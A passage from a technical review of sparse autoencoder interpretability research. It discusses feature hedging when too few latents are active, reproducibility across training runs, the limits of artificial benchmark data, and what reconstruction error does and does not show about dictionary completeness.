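A single latent along (1, 0, 0) would need a strength of only 8, while each pair needs a total of 10, so penalising total strength favours the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred between runs rose from 6% to 95%. The error and L0 each changed by less than 1%, so the error did not distinguish the reproducible dictionaries from the others. Even with the penalty, only 57% of latents across the whole dictionary recurred between runs.

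*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in short training runs, the error appeared to have stopped improving while the directions in separate SAEs were hardly more similar than random ones. Longer training made the directions more similar, so some of the disagreement between SAEs in other studies may also come from stopping training too early.

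### The wrong number of active latents

Wrong directions sometimes score better on the training objective than the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, made artificial activations from 50 perpendicular, correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present at a time. They trained one SAE normally with a limit of 5 active latents, and gave another the true directions and the same limit. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the one with the true directions.

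The trained SAE reaches a lower error than the true dictionary by mixing correlated features into its latents, which is called feature hedging. It hedges here because too few latents are active, not because it has too few latents overall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 (the number of active latents) is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training that starts there will move away from it.

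With 11 active latents, the trained SAE recovered the features exactly. With 18, it mixed some features but kept many correct ones. Starting with L0 too low and raising it to 11 during training did not fully repair the dictionary, whereas starting too high and lowering it did.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average cosine similarity between latents, which rises when many latents contain the same mixtures. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average started to rise sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Latents were also best at detecting known concepts at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The Gemma 2 9B SAE in which Engels and colleagues found equal linear and nonlinear errors has an L0 near 60. If the estimate also applies to Gemma 2 9B, many of this SAE's latents may be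 mixtures, and some of its error comes from setting L0 too low.

The estimate is rough because the curve for one Gemma layer is nearly flat over a wide range. There may also be no single correct value, since at an L0 of 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

The results on seed dependence fit this account only partly. If most SAEs have too few active latents, allowing more should bring runs with different seeds closer to the same true features. But Paulo and Belrose found that on Pythia-160M, agreement between runs fell as they raised the number of active latents. They studied MLP outputs rather than the residual stream, and the right number could be lower for MLP outputs.

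### How far artificial data can be trusted

The clearest failures come from data with known features, where recovery may be harder or easier than in real activations. Korznikov and colleagues assume that features occur independently, and argue that adding correlations would only make recovery more difficult. But their data have unusually many features for the number of dimensions. With 20 features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions, measuring one absent feature picks up interference of about 0.45. With 160 features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be about 0.26.

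Performance on artificial data also did not predict performance on a language model. TopK was by far the best design at finding the artificial features, but on Gemma, partly random versions of TopK were about as competitive with the trained SAE as partly random versions of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage came from the simplified data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat artificial data as a minimum test, because an SAE that cannot find linear features in data made entirely of them is unlikely to find them in a language model. Failing the test shows a weakness in the SAE, but neither result shows whether a language model's activations are made of such features.

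### Reading the error in both directions

A large error also doesn't show that a dictionary lacks features. In the experiment with 5 active latents, the complete dictionary had the larger error. On Korznikov and colleagues' uneven data, the TopK SAE found 43% of the features and left 29% of the variance unexplained. If those features were the most common ones, they supplied almost 99% of the variance, so nearly all of the error must have involved features the SAE had already found.

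The error does carry some information about recovery. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on the more realistic data from *SynthSAEBench*, and measured the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent:

| Design, with 20 active latents | Variance explained | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 |
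| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 |

Here the designs with less error also had better directions. But this relationship does not hold for pursuit-based SAEs, which can fit activations closely with the wrong latents.

Other scores need the same checks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests them on artificial data, using deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one with the true directions and strengths. According to Delisle and Tan, it finds that several common scores are noisy or do not track how well an SAE has recovered the features.

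A low FVU alone therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is nearly complete. The claim would be more convincing if the error also stayed low outside the dominant direction and was clearly lower than that of a random dictionary with the same size and L0, and if the latents recurred across training runs. Even then, rare features could be missing. Anyone who reads a large error as a sign of structure beyond features must likewise show that the error remains after improving the latents' directions and activation strengths and choosing a more suitable L0.
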